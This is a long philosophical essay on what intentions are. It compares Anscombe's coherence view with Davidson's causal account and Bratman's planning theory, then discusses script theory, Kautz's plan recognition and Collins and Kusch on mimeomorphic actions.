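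In §32, Anscombe imagines a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But suppose the shopper's list includes butter and he buys margarine. If the detective has written "butter", his record is wrong and he should correct it. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, so it would be absurd for him to put it right by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list.

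Many philosophers have used this example to explain how beliefs differ from desires: beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and the world is supposed to fit our desires. Millgram thinks this use conflicts with Anscombe's purpose. She was trying to describe a kind of *knowledge* for which a mismatch counts as a mistake in the performance.

The coherence account cannot easily explain why buying margarine is a mistake. If the man is shopping for a cake, margarine may fit well with the flour and sugar. His purchase is a mistake only if it fails to meet some standard. Sometimes the wider action sets that standard, as when he is making shortbread and only butter will do. But if he meant to buy butter when margarine would have worked just as well, nothing in the wider action makes the margarine a mistake. In Anscombe's example, the word "butter" on his shopping list supplies the standard. A shopper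 without a list must presumably carry the standard in some other way.

### Wanting and practical reasoning

Anscombe holds that we can understand this sort of knowledge only if we first understand practical reasoning, and for that she goes back to Aristotle. In one of his examples, roughly, a man reasons that dry food is good for men and that here is some dry food, and so he takes some. Anscombe thinks this reasoning starts from something the man wants and arrives at a way of getting it. Reading it as a proof that he ought to eat the food, with the first premise as a general rule, misunderstands its purpose, in her view.

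Practical reasoning would usually make a bad proof. One of Anscombe's sample rules is to do whatever will prevent a car accident, which nobody sane would follow without exception. People can also usually get what they want in more than one way. Millgram points out that someone who wants to avoid accidents could give up driving or drive defensively, but could not do both. The reasoning leaves him free to choose, whereas good evidence about a matter of fact may leave him only one thing to believe.

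The premises of practical reasoning do not include "I want". The first premise mentions something the person wants, and he shows that he wants it by acting on that premise. In §36, Anscombe distinguishes wanting from idle wishing, and says that the most basic sign of wanting a thing is trying to get it. A coherence theorist should welcome this, since it connects wanting with what people do rather than with a prior feeling.

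But wanting also has to make sense. We can ask what someone wants a thing for until he mentions some respect in which it is desirable, which Anscombe calls a desirability characterisation. In Millgram's example, a man is standing in a queue because he is getting tickets, getting tickets because he is riding the roller coaster, and riding it because it is fun. Fun is what makes the outing worthwhile, not a larger action to which the ride is a means. Millgram also puts revenge in this category. When a man kills his brother's killer, the killing counts as revenge because of what happened to the brother, and we understand it only if we see why that would matter to the man. A coherence theorist could describe the man as performing a wider action, avenging his brother, but we would still need to see why the brother's death mattered to him.

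In §42, Anscombe says that it would be absurd to write out practical reasoning in full, as if people went through every step in their heads. Its purpose is to display an order, which she says is the same one she described in her pump example. This passage comes closest to a coherence account. It explains how someone can act for a purpose without rehearsing it. But the order is one of descriptions, and Anscombe expects the agent to know them.

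### Practical knowledge

Anscombe calls the agent's knowledge of what he is intentionally doing practical knowledge. In §45, she compares it to the knowledge of a man who directs a project without seeing it. He can say what the workers are building without waiting for a report, because he has given the orders. Ordinary knowledge comes from the thing known, but in §48 she describes practical knowledge, in a phrase borrowed from Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands". She argues that many of our words for human behaviour describe events as the carrying out of intentions. For example, a customer who hands a clerk two pieces of paper may be paying his gas bill, but it would be hard to describe his action that way if he had no idea that he was paying for anything.

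But if the workers ignore the orders, the director will be wrong about what they are building, and Anscombe acknowledges that it is a problem how he can then be said to have knowledge. Speaks discusses a related example, in which someone tries to make ten carbon copies at once and has to check at the end whether he has succeeded. If he has, he made ten copies intentionally without knowing that he was doing so. Kieran Setiya responds by weakening the principle, claiming only that whenever someone acts intentionally, there is *something* he is doing in the belief that he is doing it. The copyist, for example, believes that he is writing. The weaker principle seems true, but we can no longer use it to identify which actions are intentional. If I flip a light switch and unintentionally alert a burglar, I also believe that I am flipping the switch.

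Anscombe also discusses failure in §31. The man says he is replenishing the water supply, but there is a hole in the pipe. She denies that the hole contradicts him in the way a person would by saying "Oh, no, you aren't" and setting out to stop him. Millgram endorses Will Small's explanation that the hole blocks only one way of doing what the man intends, since the man could mend the pipe or carry the water in a bucket.

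This partly answers the failure objection, because a wider action can continue when one of its steps fails. It helps less if the man never finds out about the hole. He pumps all afternoon and goes home satisfied, though no water has reached the house. He intended all along to replenish the supply. Anscombe can say that he was organising his pumping to that end, but this again describes the pumping as *he* understood it.

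Speaks has a more general doubt. If someone asks how I know, without observing myself, that I am walking to the refrigerator, it seems natural to answer that I am doing it intentionally. In that case the intention explains the knowledge, and we still need an account of the intention. If Anscombe is right that the knowledge explains the intention, the coherence account has a different problem, because intentional action would then depend on something the agent knows and not only on how her actions outwardly fit together.

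### Whether she denied that intention is a state

Commentators disagree about how much of this Anscombe meant as a theory. Wiseman describes a consensus since the 1960s that Anscombe took intentional action to be more basic than the mental state of intending. On this reading, intentions can still be mental states, provided that we explain them in terms of action. Davidson at first tried to do without such states, but gave up because people can intend things they have not begun to act on.

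Wiseman thinks the consensus is wrong and that Anscombe was not offering a theory of action. In 1956, Anscombe had publicly opposed Oxford's decision to award an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who ordered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On Wiseman's account, Anscombe's disputes over ethics in those years convinced her that moral philosophers had lost sight of the question "What is she doing?" *Intention* describes how we use that question and the concepts that go with it. Judith Jarvis, reviewing the book in 1959, also praised it for its picture of a concept.

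The wording of §1 gives this some support. Richard Moran and Martin Stone point out in *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* that the first of the three uses Anscombe separates there is the *expression* of intention, as when someone says "I'm going for a walk", although philosophers usually take it to be *having* an intention. Melamed develops a similar idea. When we say that someone else is writing, we report what he is doing, but when he says "I'm writing to inform her", he expresses his own understanding of it. We learn the intention with which he is writing by putting our question together with his answer.

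Millgram attributes a more radical view to Anscombe. He thinks her pump example is meant to make us stop asking whether intentions are mental states, because we have already found the intention in the action's form.

The more modest reading, that Anscombe denies only that the state comes first, fits the text better. She says that an intention can be complete even if its owner does nothing to carry it out, which she could hardly have said if she thought that there were no intentions apart from actions. In §50, she extends her account to intentions for the future by saying that "Why?" applies to them too. If the woman says "I'm going to take Mother a cup at five", we can ask why, and she will give a reason for doing it, not evidence that it will happen. This explains how to recognise an expression of intention, but not what the woman's intention consists in if she keeps it to herself.

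### Actions with a different shape

Unlike working the pump, doodling on an envelope is an intentional action that isn't part of anything larger. Anscombe argues in §20 that intentional actions can't all be like this, because if people always answered "for no particular reason", there would be no such question as "Why?" and no intentional action. Speaks replies that people in such a world might lack the *concept* of intentional action and still act intentionally.

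A coherence theorist can also deal with the doodler by looking at the parts of his action. His doodling may not be part of a wider action, but he is moving the pencil to the left because he is doodling. Moran and Stone therefore suggest that an action is intentional if it can *answer* the question "Why?" about something else. Anscombe's own formula is that we can ask the question about the action itself, and the reviewer of *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks her text gives less support to their version. Moran and Stone reply that it is implicit in her picture of actions nested inside one another. Their version suits the coherence account better than her formula does.

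Millgram objects more broadly that people also organise what they do in ways that have little to do with means and ends. Children walking along a pavement avoid the cracks, chanting that stepping on one will break their mother's back. They don't really believe this, so they have just adopted an odd rule about where to put their feet and are not trying to protect her. A story can also organise what someone does, and Millgram denies that this organisation is just a sequence of means and ends.

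The coherence account can handle the children by treating each long stride as part of a game of avoiding the cracks. Millgram's other examples are harder. Someone learning a new skill goes through a phase in which he doesn't know what he is doing, and artists often work like this too. Some people choose video games designed to make them feel clumsy. In what Talbot Brewer calls dialectical activities, people are always working out what they are aiming at, and for some people writing a paper is like this.

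If we ask such a writer why she just wrote a particular paragraph, she can truthfully say that she is writing a paper. But that answer would explain any other paragraph equally well, and she may not yet be able to say what the paper will argue.

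## The case for states of mind: Davidson's causes and Bratman's plans

"I'm writing a paper" does little to explain why someone wrote a particular paragraph if a dozen others would have suited the paper as well. The opposite problem arises when one action suits two wider actions equally well but the agent does it for the sake of only one. Donald Davidson based his case for the mental-state account on this possibility. When he published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that a person's reasons could not cause anything. In an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude. These philosophers would have denied that his decision caused him to kneel.

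### Explaining by redescribing

In A. I. Melden's *Free Action* (1961), a driver raises his arm, and we understand why when we learn that he is signalling a turn. We can now describe the same movement in terms of the road and the rules for drivers, but we have learned nothing about what happened before his arm went up. Melden thought that causes were irrelevant to this kind of understanding.

Georg Henrik von Wright defended a later version in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971). He held that behaviour is intentional because of its place in a story about the agent, not because of something behind the behaviour. His model for such a story was a practical inference in which a man intends to bring something about, thinks he can do so only by acting in a certain way, and therefore sets himself to act that way. Von Wright denied that the intention and the belief cause the action, because he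 thought nobody could establish that the man had them without relying on what the man went on to do.

A story that includes an intention and a belief is not yet a coherence account. Von Wright also saw that someone can have both and still not act. He imagined an assassin who stands in front of a tyrant, aims a loaded revolver and does not fire. Doctors find nothing wrong with him, and he insists that he neither changed his mind nor came to see the situation differently. Von Wright could not rule this out, and concluded that the practical inference from intention and belief to action is binding only once the action has taken place. Practical inference may therefore help us understand what people have done, but it does not explain what the assassin's intention consisted in while he stood there.

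### One poisoning, two motives

Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints the 1963 paper, in which he agrees that we redescribe an action when we give the reason for it. But we often redescribe an event by mentioning its cause. If we say that an injured man was burned, we redescribe his injury and say what caused it. Placing an action in a larger pattern doesn't rule out a causal explanation either, because a cause and its effect also form a pattern.

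Davidson's main argument is that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Melden's driver is approaching a turn and knows that he ought to signal and how to do so. If he raises his arm, perhaps he counts as signalling, but he may have raised it to wave to a friend. We still need to know whether he raised it *because* he had a reason to signal, and Davidson's challenge is to explain this "because".

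Davidson's paper also contains a harder case, in which someone poisons Charles while wanting both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. Davidson uses it to show that people can be wrong about their own motives. Suppose that Charles is dying slowly and his heir gives him the poison. Fetching the cup, mixing the poison and holding the cup to Charles's lips are means both to sparing him pain and to getting him out of the way. Suppose also that the heir acted only out of pity, although he would have liked the house too.

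A coherence theorist can look for a difference in what else the heir does. Perhaps he chose a painless poison, or had already asked an estate agent to value the house. But there may have been only one poison available, and a man who killed out of pity may still sell the house he inherits. We can complete the story so that everything he does fits both wider actions, sparing Charles pain and clearing the way to his inheritance. The theorist can't reply that the heir did only the first intentionally, because that is the difference we were trying to explain.

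Davidson answers that the heir's desire to spare Charles pain, together with his belief that the poison would do it, caused him to give Charles the poison, and that his desire for the house did not.

*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that Davidson's case rests on contrasts like this one, where somebody acts on one reason rather than another. It also argues that a causal theorist can explain the contrast only by adding that some reasons move people more strongly than others, which opponents of causal theories can say too. If so, Davidson's case is incomplete until somebody shows that causes give the better account of motivational strength. But this does little for the coherence account, since strength is a property of the heir's motives, not of how his actions fit together.

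### What Davidson's causes are

For Davidson, the "primary reason" for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. He calls the attitude a "pro attitude", a term that covers desires, moral principles and lifelong tastes as well as passing whims, such as a man's yen to drink a can of paint, which he may have without ever thinking it worth doing.

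This deals easily with the novelty objection, because the woman who steams open her lodger's letter needs only a want and a belief, not an established practice.

Davidson also answers Ryle and Melden. He avoids Ryle's regress of acts of will by pointing out that some causes, such as wants and beliefs, have no agents. Melden had demanded an event common to every case of raising one's arm. Davidson admits that there isn't one, but replies that no single kind of event causes every bridge to collapse either. When a driver raises his arm to signal a turn, the event is that he notices the turn coming up.

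Another objection was that causes require laws, and there is no law for predicting what people with a given desire will do. Davidson accepts that causes require laws but denies that the laws must be stated in terms of desires. He imagines that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on those pages. Similarly, the heir's pity may have caused the poisoning even if the only law covering the case belongs to neurology or physics.

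### The climber who lets go

The causal answer has its own difficulty, which Davidson explains in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his hands loosen. They would give him a reason to let go, and they cause him to let go, but he does not do it intentionally.

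Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In another example, which Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that events must follow the route the agent had in mind, from trigger to bullet to body. This may deal with the pigs, but it does not help with the climber, because his case goes wrong earlier, between his attitudes and the movement of his hands. We could also require that the belief and desire first cause him to *want* to loosen his hold, but that want might unnerve him too.

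Davidson concluded that attitudes must cause an action "in the right way", but despaired of saying what the right way was. In 1963 he had thought that someone would be able to define it without circularity. Brewer thinks the climber's case goes wrong because his attitudes do not produce the slip *by* giving him a reason for it. This seems right, but it does not explain how something's being a reason can affect what a person's hands do.

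The climber case is no easier for a coherence theorist to explain. Loosening his hold was an effective way of getting rid of the weight, so from the outside it fits that wider action. If a coherence theorist replies that it was not *his means* of doing so, we can ask what makes something a person's means. Russell's version, as he admits, does not explain what makes a movement an exercise of know-how.

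Davidson's challenge also stands despite deviant causal chains. The climber case shows that attitudes can cause an action without being the agent's reasons for it. But to distinguish the heir's pity from his greed, Davidson needs only the claim that attitudes must cause an action to be the agent's reasons for it.

### Answers without causes

Davidson presented his view as the best explanation available, so its strength depends on its rivals.

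Some of these rivals keep causal explanation but don't treat mental states as the causes. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, distinguishes the claim that "because" is causal in "he did it because..." from the claim that the agent's reason is a mental state that causes his action. If I water my plants at dusk, my reason may be that water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. I have to be aware of this fact about water, but my reason is the fact, not my awareness of it. Alvarez also describes philosophers who think that "she's my sister" or "to get home as early as possible" can explain an action completely. But when someone acts on a mistake, the explanation apparently has to mention what he believed. If a man goes upstairs for a camera that is in the cellar, we can't explain this by saying the camera is upstairs.

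Other philosophers take purpose to be basic. George Wilson, Scott Sehon and G. F. Schueler hold, in different ways, that explanations of the form "he did it in order to..." are teleological, meaning that they cite a goal, and cannot be reduced to causal ones. For Wilson, the heir directed his behaviour at sparing Charles pain. Sehon emphasises that we discover such goals by looking for the interpretation on which the person's behaviour makes the most sense from his own point of view. They answer the challenge by saying that the heir gave the poison in order to spare Charles pain and not in order to inherit. This may be true without depending on causes. But a theory that treats "in order to" as basic cannot also explain it by the way actions fit together, so a coherence theorist who borrows the answer gives up the reduction.

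Harry Frankfurt's "The Problem of Action" (1978) takes the climber to show that causal theorists should ask whether a person is guiding a movement while it happens, rather than what happened before it. In his example, a driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the car is still under his guidance if he is ready and able to intervene. The climber, by contrast, does not guide his hands as they slip. Frankfurt's idea separates a slip from an action better than Davidson's does, but it does not by itself separate the heir's two motives, because the heir guides the cup to Charles's lips either way. To find out what he is guiding it towards, we have to ask when he would have intervened.

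### What the heir would have done

Like Ryle, an opponent of causal theories can reply to Davidson's challenge by appealing to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Perhaps the heir counts as acting out of pity if he would still have given the poison if the house had been going to somebody else, but would not have given it if Charles had been comfortable. These counterfactuals mention neither causes nor states of mind.

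The reply works less well if a second motive would have led to the same act. Suppose the heir acted out of pity, but would have poisoned Charles out of greed if Charles had been comfortable. Then he would have done it without the pain, and also without the house, although only the pain moved him. A defender of the reply can look for finer differences. If a doctor had arrived with morphine while the heir was raising the cup, the heir might have put it down, even if greed had made him pick it up again a minute later. Such differences probably exist in most real cases.

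But we can still ask what makes it true that he would have put down the cup. Imagine a second heir who makes exactly the same movements in the same circumstances but would have ignored the doctor. Their actual actions cohere in the same way, so that coherence can't explain the difference. It is hard to believe that nothing explains it, and that two men alike in every present respect could still differ in what they would have done. We don't think that only one of two identical lumps of sugar would dissolve in water.

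Davidson also notes that we learn something when told that a lump dissolved because it is soluble, but we would learn more from its crystalline structure. He adds that desires are more than dispositions to act. People also express them in feelings and in actions for which those desires are not the reason, and they usually know what they want without evidence.

So it seems that something about the heir at the time must make the counterfactuals true. It could be a feature of his whole brain rather than a conscious thought or a sentence stored in his head, and we might never be able to match it neatly with the words "to spare Charles pain". A coherence theorist could accept such a state and refuse to call it a desire or an intention. But the state explains much of what the mental-state account explains by desires and intentions, and it isn't a relation among the things he actually did.

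### The squirrel house

In 1963, Davidson did not treat intentions as states, and he expected intentions for the future to be easy to explain once he had explained intentional action. He later wrote that he had been wrong and that they were the hardest to explain.

In "Intending" (1978), Davidson describes someone who intends to build a squirrel house. This person may never have deliberated about it or decided to do it, and may never nail two boards together. Davidson calls this *pure intending*. Since there is no action, there is nothing for the belief and desire to cause or for us to redescribe.

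Davidson argues that any action that takes time or preparation involves something like pure intending, so pure intending is not a special case that tells us little about ordinary action. His example is writing the word "action". As he writes the letter "a", he intends to go on to write the rest, and it is hard to see how his attitude towards the whole word differs from the attitude he had a moment before he began. But the same continuity could instead suggest that intending is an early stage of acting, an idea that naive action theorists later developed.

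Davidson considers several things that pure intending might be. It could be the result of an action, forming an intention, but this tells us little about the resulting state. It could be a promise or a command to oneself, but someone who changes his mind about the squirrel house does not owe himself an apology, as he might owe one to a person he had promised. It could also be a belief that one will do the thing.

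Davidson answers this last suggestion with the case of a man who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies and doubts that he is succeeding. If people can doubt that they are succeeding at what they are now doing intentionally, Davidson sees no reason why an intention for the future should require more confidence. H. P. Grice disagreed. He imagined a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday and then adds that he may be in prison by then. Grice thought the man does not, strictly speaking, intend to go. Davidson thinks he does, and that his first remark was misleading but accurate.

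The carbon copy example does little to undermine the coherence account, because a coherence theorist can point to the ten carbons and the unusual pressure, which together make little sense unless the man is making ten copies. If the tenth sheet turns out blank, she can say that he was trying to make ten. In the squirrel house example, she has nothing similar to point to.

Davidson concluded that an intention is a judgement that the action is desirable, made outright and not just in view of some particular consideration. This account makes pure intending a state of mind, but it explains little about what people use that state for.

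### What plans are for

In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman begins with intentions for the future, deliberately reversing Anscombe's decision to begin with intentional action. He thinks people need intentions for the future to coordinate their activities over time and with one another. His book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) develops this into a theory of planning.

Suppose that on Monday a woman decides to visit her sister on Saturday. Her plan is *partial*, because she has not yet decided whether to take the train or the bus. It is *hierarchical*, because her choice of transport will serve the visit, and she can reconsider how to travel without reconsidering the visit. When a friend suggests lunch on Saturday, she says she is busy, without weighing lunch against seeing her sister. She has to work out how to get there before Saturday, so she looks up the train and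 bus times.

Her desires alone would not lead her to do all this. She can want both the lunch and the visit without being irrational, even if she knows she can't have both. But if she *intends* both, she breaks Bratman's consistency requirement, as Bill did when he intended to meet both Carla and Dan. Intentions also settle ties. If she finds the train and the bus equally attractive and has decided on the train, her desires and beliefs about the two do not explain why she is walking to the station.

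The theory also helps distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee. Bratman considers a runner who expects a marathon to wear down his shoes. If he intends to be at the track by nine, he thinks about how to get there, but he does not think about how to wear down his shoes. Similarly, the man at Anscombe's pump who only wants his pay knows that the household will be poisoned but does not look for ways to make sure of it. This explains the difference better than a little speech to himself would, though it again depends on how he is disposed to think and not only on how he pumps.

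### Two targets, one player

Bratman uses a thought experiment about a video game to argue against what he calls the Simple View, that whenever people do something intentionally, they intend to do it.

A player in a difficult game is trying to guide a missile into a target. He doubts he will succeed, but he is skilled, and he hits the target in the way he was trying to. He hits it intentionally, and so far we can say that he also intended to hit it.

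Next, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally. Since he was trying just as hard to hit target 2, he presumably had the same attitude towards both.

Finally, suppose that the player knows the two games are linked. He can hit either target, but the machines shut down if he is about to hit both at once. Hitting either one earns a reward, and he reckons that going for both gives him the best chance of getting it. He hits target 1. On the Simple View, he must have intended to hit target 1, and by symmetry he must have intended to hit target 2. But he knew that he could not hit both, so his intentions would have been inconsistent and he would have been irrational. Bratman thinks that the player's strategy was perfectly reasonable, and concludes that he hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it.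 Perhaps he intended only to *try* to hit each target.

One could object that all the player did intentionally was hit one target or the other. Bratman replies that the player was watching target 1 and adjusting his left hand to it, and stopped because he saw he had hit that target. This is different from firing a single shot at two targets close together.

The example is also awkward for a coherence account. The player moves his left hand as a means to hitting target 1 and his right hand as a means to hitting target 2. If intentions consist in such means-end relations, he intends to hit each target. A coherence theorist can reply that he does nothing wrong, because both sets of movements belong to a wider action, going for the reward. That seems correct, but she must still either deny that he intends to hit each target, and explain why these means-end relations do not count, or accept that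 he has two intentions which he knows cannot both succeed, and say that this is sometimes all right.

### Which explains which

Bratman's theory reverses the order of explanation in the coherence account. On the coherence account, the woman intends to visit her sister because her actions this week, such as refusing lunch, looking up trains and packing a bag, fit together as parts of visiting her. Bratman argues that they fit together because she intends to visit her sister and requires her other intentions to be consistent with that one. The actions might otherwise have been unrelated.

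The best reply is probably that planning is itself something people do. When the woman refuses the lunch, she is already keeping Saturday free for the visit, and when she looks up the trains, she is already arranging to go. These are steps in the wider action, so we don't need a mental state to unify them. The consistency requirement can then apply directly to what people are doing. If she accepts the lunch as well, she is arranging two things but can complete only one, and each arrangement interferes with the other. We can criticise her for that as we would criticise someone who packed a suitcase with one hand and emptied it with the other.

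This accounts for much of what Bratman describes, but it has trouble with plans that have not yet required anything. If no friend suggests lunch, the woman refuses nothing, although she *would* have refused. Bratman also describes planning to stop at a bookshop on his way home, knowing that once on his bicycle he may go into "automatic pilot" and forget. Suppose he forgets and cycles home by his usual route, as he would have done without the plan. None of his actions was a step towards the bookshop, but at his front door he can say, with annoyance, that he had meant to stop there.

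Bratman's account gives the coherence theorist some support when it comes to the small movements within an action. A skilled basketball player who takes a jump shot has to stop on his left foot. He knows this, and if his foot is injured and he notices what he is doing, we would say that he stops on it intentionally. But he need not *intend* to stop on it. His plan may be only to take the shot, because people plan at a level of detail that suits their skills. His steps, jump and wrist movement fit together closely because he has practised the shot, not because he has a separate intention for each. A woman who has made tea every day for forty years may likewise intend only to make tea, and warm the pot before reaching for the caddy out of habit.

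## Scripts: defining actions by their place in a standard sequence, 1975 to 2018

A woman who has made tea every day for forty years goes through a sequence of actions that most of her neighbours would recognise. In the 1970s Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, and the psychologist Robert Abelson called such sequences scripts. They wanted computers to understand stories, which leave out most of what happens, and were not defending a theory of intention. But a coherence theorist needs a way to tell which wider action a piece of behaviour belongs to, and scripts seem to provide one.

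### The restaurant script

Schank and Abelson's standard example, in *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977), is a meal in a restaurant. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) lists the script's roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier and owner) and its props, such as tables, a menu and a bill. The entry conditions are that the customer is hungry and has money. The script has four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. Each scene is made up of smaller actions, each of which makes the next possible. As a result of these actions, the customer is no longer hungry and has less money, and the owner has more money.

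A program with this script can fill in what a story omits. Suppose the story is that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, and later paid and left. The program uses the word "restaurant" to select the script, and assigns John the role of customer and lasagna the role of food. It can then answer that John ate the lasagna and that somebody brought him a bill, although the story mentions neither.

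Two years before the book, Schank had pointed out in *Using Knowledge to Understand* that ordinary grammar relies on the same knowledge. We can say that John asked "the waitress" to yell at "the chef" without having introduced either. The word "restaurant" isn't always enough to select the script, though, since a program that reads about a delivery of fuel oil to a restaurant should not start looking for a menu.

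Schank's paper also shows how an action's place in a sequence can determine what the action is. He builds scripts from a small set of primitive actions, one of which, ATRANS, is any transfer of possession. Tipping the waitress and paying the cashier are both ATRANS, and Schank adds that in a fancy restaurant the customer may also need an ATRANS of money to get a table. So a man might hand over a banknote three times in an evening, at the door to get a table, after the meal as a tip, and at the till to pay the bill. Wittgenstein said that intentions are embedded in customs, and a script describes such a custom explicitly enough for a computer to use.

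Scripts still rely on psychology, however. Hunger is one of the restaurant script's entry conditions, and "customer decides on food" is one of its actions. Bower and colleagues also define a script as a memory structure in a person's head. A coherence theorist can probably accept a memory structure, as Russell accepts know-how. But knowing all about restaurants doesn't explain why John is in one and not at the cinema. According to Bower and colleagues, a person planning what to do chooses a script whose usual result matches her current goal, so she must have the goal before she chooses the script.

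### What people remember about the dentist

A script can define actions only if people agree about what it contains. Bower and colleagues first asked students to write a completely common, boring story about an event such as a lecture, but the students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures. They then asked 161 Stanford students to list about twenty things that people generally do in one of five situations. The 33 students given the restaurant mentioned 730 actions in total, and only four of these were mentioned by only one student. This is a lot of agreement, but it doesn't show that everyone has the same script, because Stanford undergraduates are a fairly uniform group.

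In a second experiment, thirty students read ten stories about routine activities and marked where one part ended and the next began, without being told how many parts to find. The researchers split the group in half and compared where the two halves had put their marks. The correlations were between .94 and .99. In the restaurant story, students put marks at points such as after the customer sat down and after he gave his order.

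Bower and colleagues conclude that people store a routine as a tree, with small actions grouped under larger ones. They add that we can often answer "Why?" by moving one level up the tree. If someone asks why we spoke to the waiter, we can say that we were ordering. To answer "How?", we move one level down, and at the bottom the only answer left is "I just did it". Anscombe had found the same order by questioning the man at the pump. But Bower and colleagues also say that we may identify the actions in the tree with the agent's goals.

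The best-known experiments are about false memories. Forty-five students read eighteen short stories, including one about John visiting the doctor. Each story gave only some of the actions in its script. The students spent half an hour writing down two unrelated stories, then rated test sentences from 1 ("very sure I did not read this sentence") to 7 ("very sure I did read it").

Students who had read only one story based on a script gave sentences from that story an average rating of 5.46. They gave false sentences, which typically paired a character with the wrong action or place, an average of 1.71. Actions that belonged to the script but were not in the story averaged 3.91. The average for these unstated actions rose to 4.62 when students had also read a second story based on the same script, such as Bill's trip to the dentist, and to 4.81 when they had read a third.

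Some of this increase may come from mixing up John and Bill. But in a few cases the actions in the two stories were different. A nurse checks John's blood pressure and weight, while a dental hygienist X-rays Bill's teeth. Both are preliminary steps that an assistant carries out before the professional arrives, but they have little else in common. For unmentioned actions of this sort, the average rating was 2.73 after one story and 4.73 after two or three. The researchers warn that they had not balanced the experiment for this comparison. If the result is right, people group actions by their place in a sequence, even when the movements look nothing alike.

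These experiments support the weak claim about evidence, that people understand what others do by fitting it into larger actions. The subjects were readers, so the experiments cannot show what the intentions of a real patient or customer consist in. Bower and colleagues also describe how such interpretations go wrong when someone only seems to be following a script. A guest at a state dinner who doesn't know the etiquette may get through the meal by copying his neighbours. A quarterback pretends to run at the defensive line so that the defenders will leave room for a pass.

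### The fewest plans that cover the facts

In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen turned this kind of understanding into a problem for an algorithm: find the smallest set of top-level actions that accounts for all the observed actions. Top-level actions are those that aren't part of a larger action. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, develops the idea in full. His program starts with a hierarchy of action types, which lists the parts of each action and records which actions are kinds of others, as making a pasta dish is a kind of preparing a meal.

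Suppose we give the program a small hierarchy for the kitchen, with three top-level actions:

- making tea, which includes boiling water and taking down the teapot
- filling a hot-water bottle, which includes boiling water and fetching the rubber bottle
- descaling the kettle, which includes boiling water and adding citric acid

The first observation is that the woman boils water. Nothing follows yet, because in the hierarchy making tea involves boiling water, but not the reverse. So Kautz assumes that the hierarchy is complete, which means that every lower-level action is part of some top-level action in the list. It now follows that she is making tea, filling a hot-water bottle or descaling the kettle.

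She then takes down the teapot, which appears only under making tea. So she is making tea, but she might have boiled the water to descale the kettle and decided separately to make tea. Kautz's second assumption, that there are as few top-level actions as possible unless there is reason to think otherwise, rules this out. Making tea accounts for both observations, so the program treats boiling the water as part of it.

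If she also fetches the rubber bottle, no single top-level action covers all three observations, so the program needs two, making tea and filling the bottle. She could have boiled the water for either or both. Kautz's theory allows only conclusions that hold in all the simplest explanations, so it doesn't determine which. If she boiled the water only for tea and then filled the bottle with what was left, the program cannot determine this, so the translation into logic does not answer Davidson's challenge.

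Kautz notes that his framework does not explicitly represent goals or beliefs. It works with the parts, wholes and kinds of actions, so it is about as close as anyone in computing has come to a formal coherence account.

One of Kautz's examples is a man who gets a gun and goes to a bank. In Kautz's hierarchy, these are the two steps of robbing a bank, so the observer has seen every step. But the man may be cashing a cheque on his way to go hunting. To conclude that he is robbing the bank, the observer must also assume that the two actions are steps *of one robbery*. The program adds this assumption by preferring one plan to two. That is a sensible policy for an observer, but whether the man is robbing the bank does not depend on which explanation is shorter. The coherence account was supposed to explain what makes two actions parts of the same wider action, but Kautz's algorithm assumes an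 answer and works out the consequences. Later programs compare the probabilities of the explanations and identify plans more accurately, but they don't explain this either.

The program also needs someone to describe what it observes. It receives the description "boils water" rather than a record of hand movements and steam. Kautz asks how an observer gets from seeing a man move his hands to seeing him roll out dough, and says that few researchers have tried to solve this problem. Anscombe would have expected the difficulty, since the same movements can be described in many ways.

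### Actions that change with the company

Scripts suit actions that people do in much the same way each time. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch try to separate these actions from the rest. They arrange actions in trees, with a wider action at the top and the actions that carry it out below. For each action, they ask whether people expect the behaviour to vary with the social context.

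A golfer tries to repeat the same swing, and someone who reproduced the movement exactly would have reproduced everything that matters about it. Collins and Kusch call such actions mimeomorphic, because people can do them by mimicking behaviour. But a man who sends the same love letter every week, or sends it to two people, has misunderstood what he is supposed to be doing. Collins and Kusch call actions like writing a love letter polimorphic, spelled with an "i" after *polis*, the Greek word for a city and its community.

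A single tree can contain both kinds of action. If the woman offers a visitor tea, switching on the kettle is mimeomorphic, and a bedside tea-maker with a timer can do the equivalent. But making the offer is polimorphic, so there is no single behaviour for a machine to copy. She might press a cup on a neighbour who has just had bad news, wait for a builder to finish what he is doing, and offer nothing to a bailiff.

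Collins and Kusch concluded that machines cannot act, but can mimic mimeomorphic actions. They thought machines could not mimic polimorphic actions, because knowing what to do on a new occasion takes the understanding people get from living in a society. Language models now write love letters and adjust them to suit a shy student or a couple married for forty years, which counts against this claim if it is a prediction about what machines can produce. A defender could reply that the models learned from text written by people who do live in societies, or that producing the words of a love letter is not the same as writing one to somebody. The second reply may well be right, but it concerns what the output counts as rather than what machines can produce.

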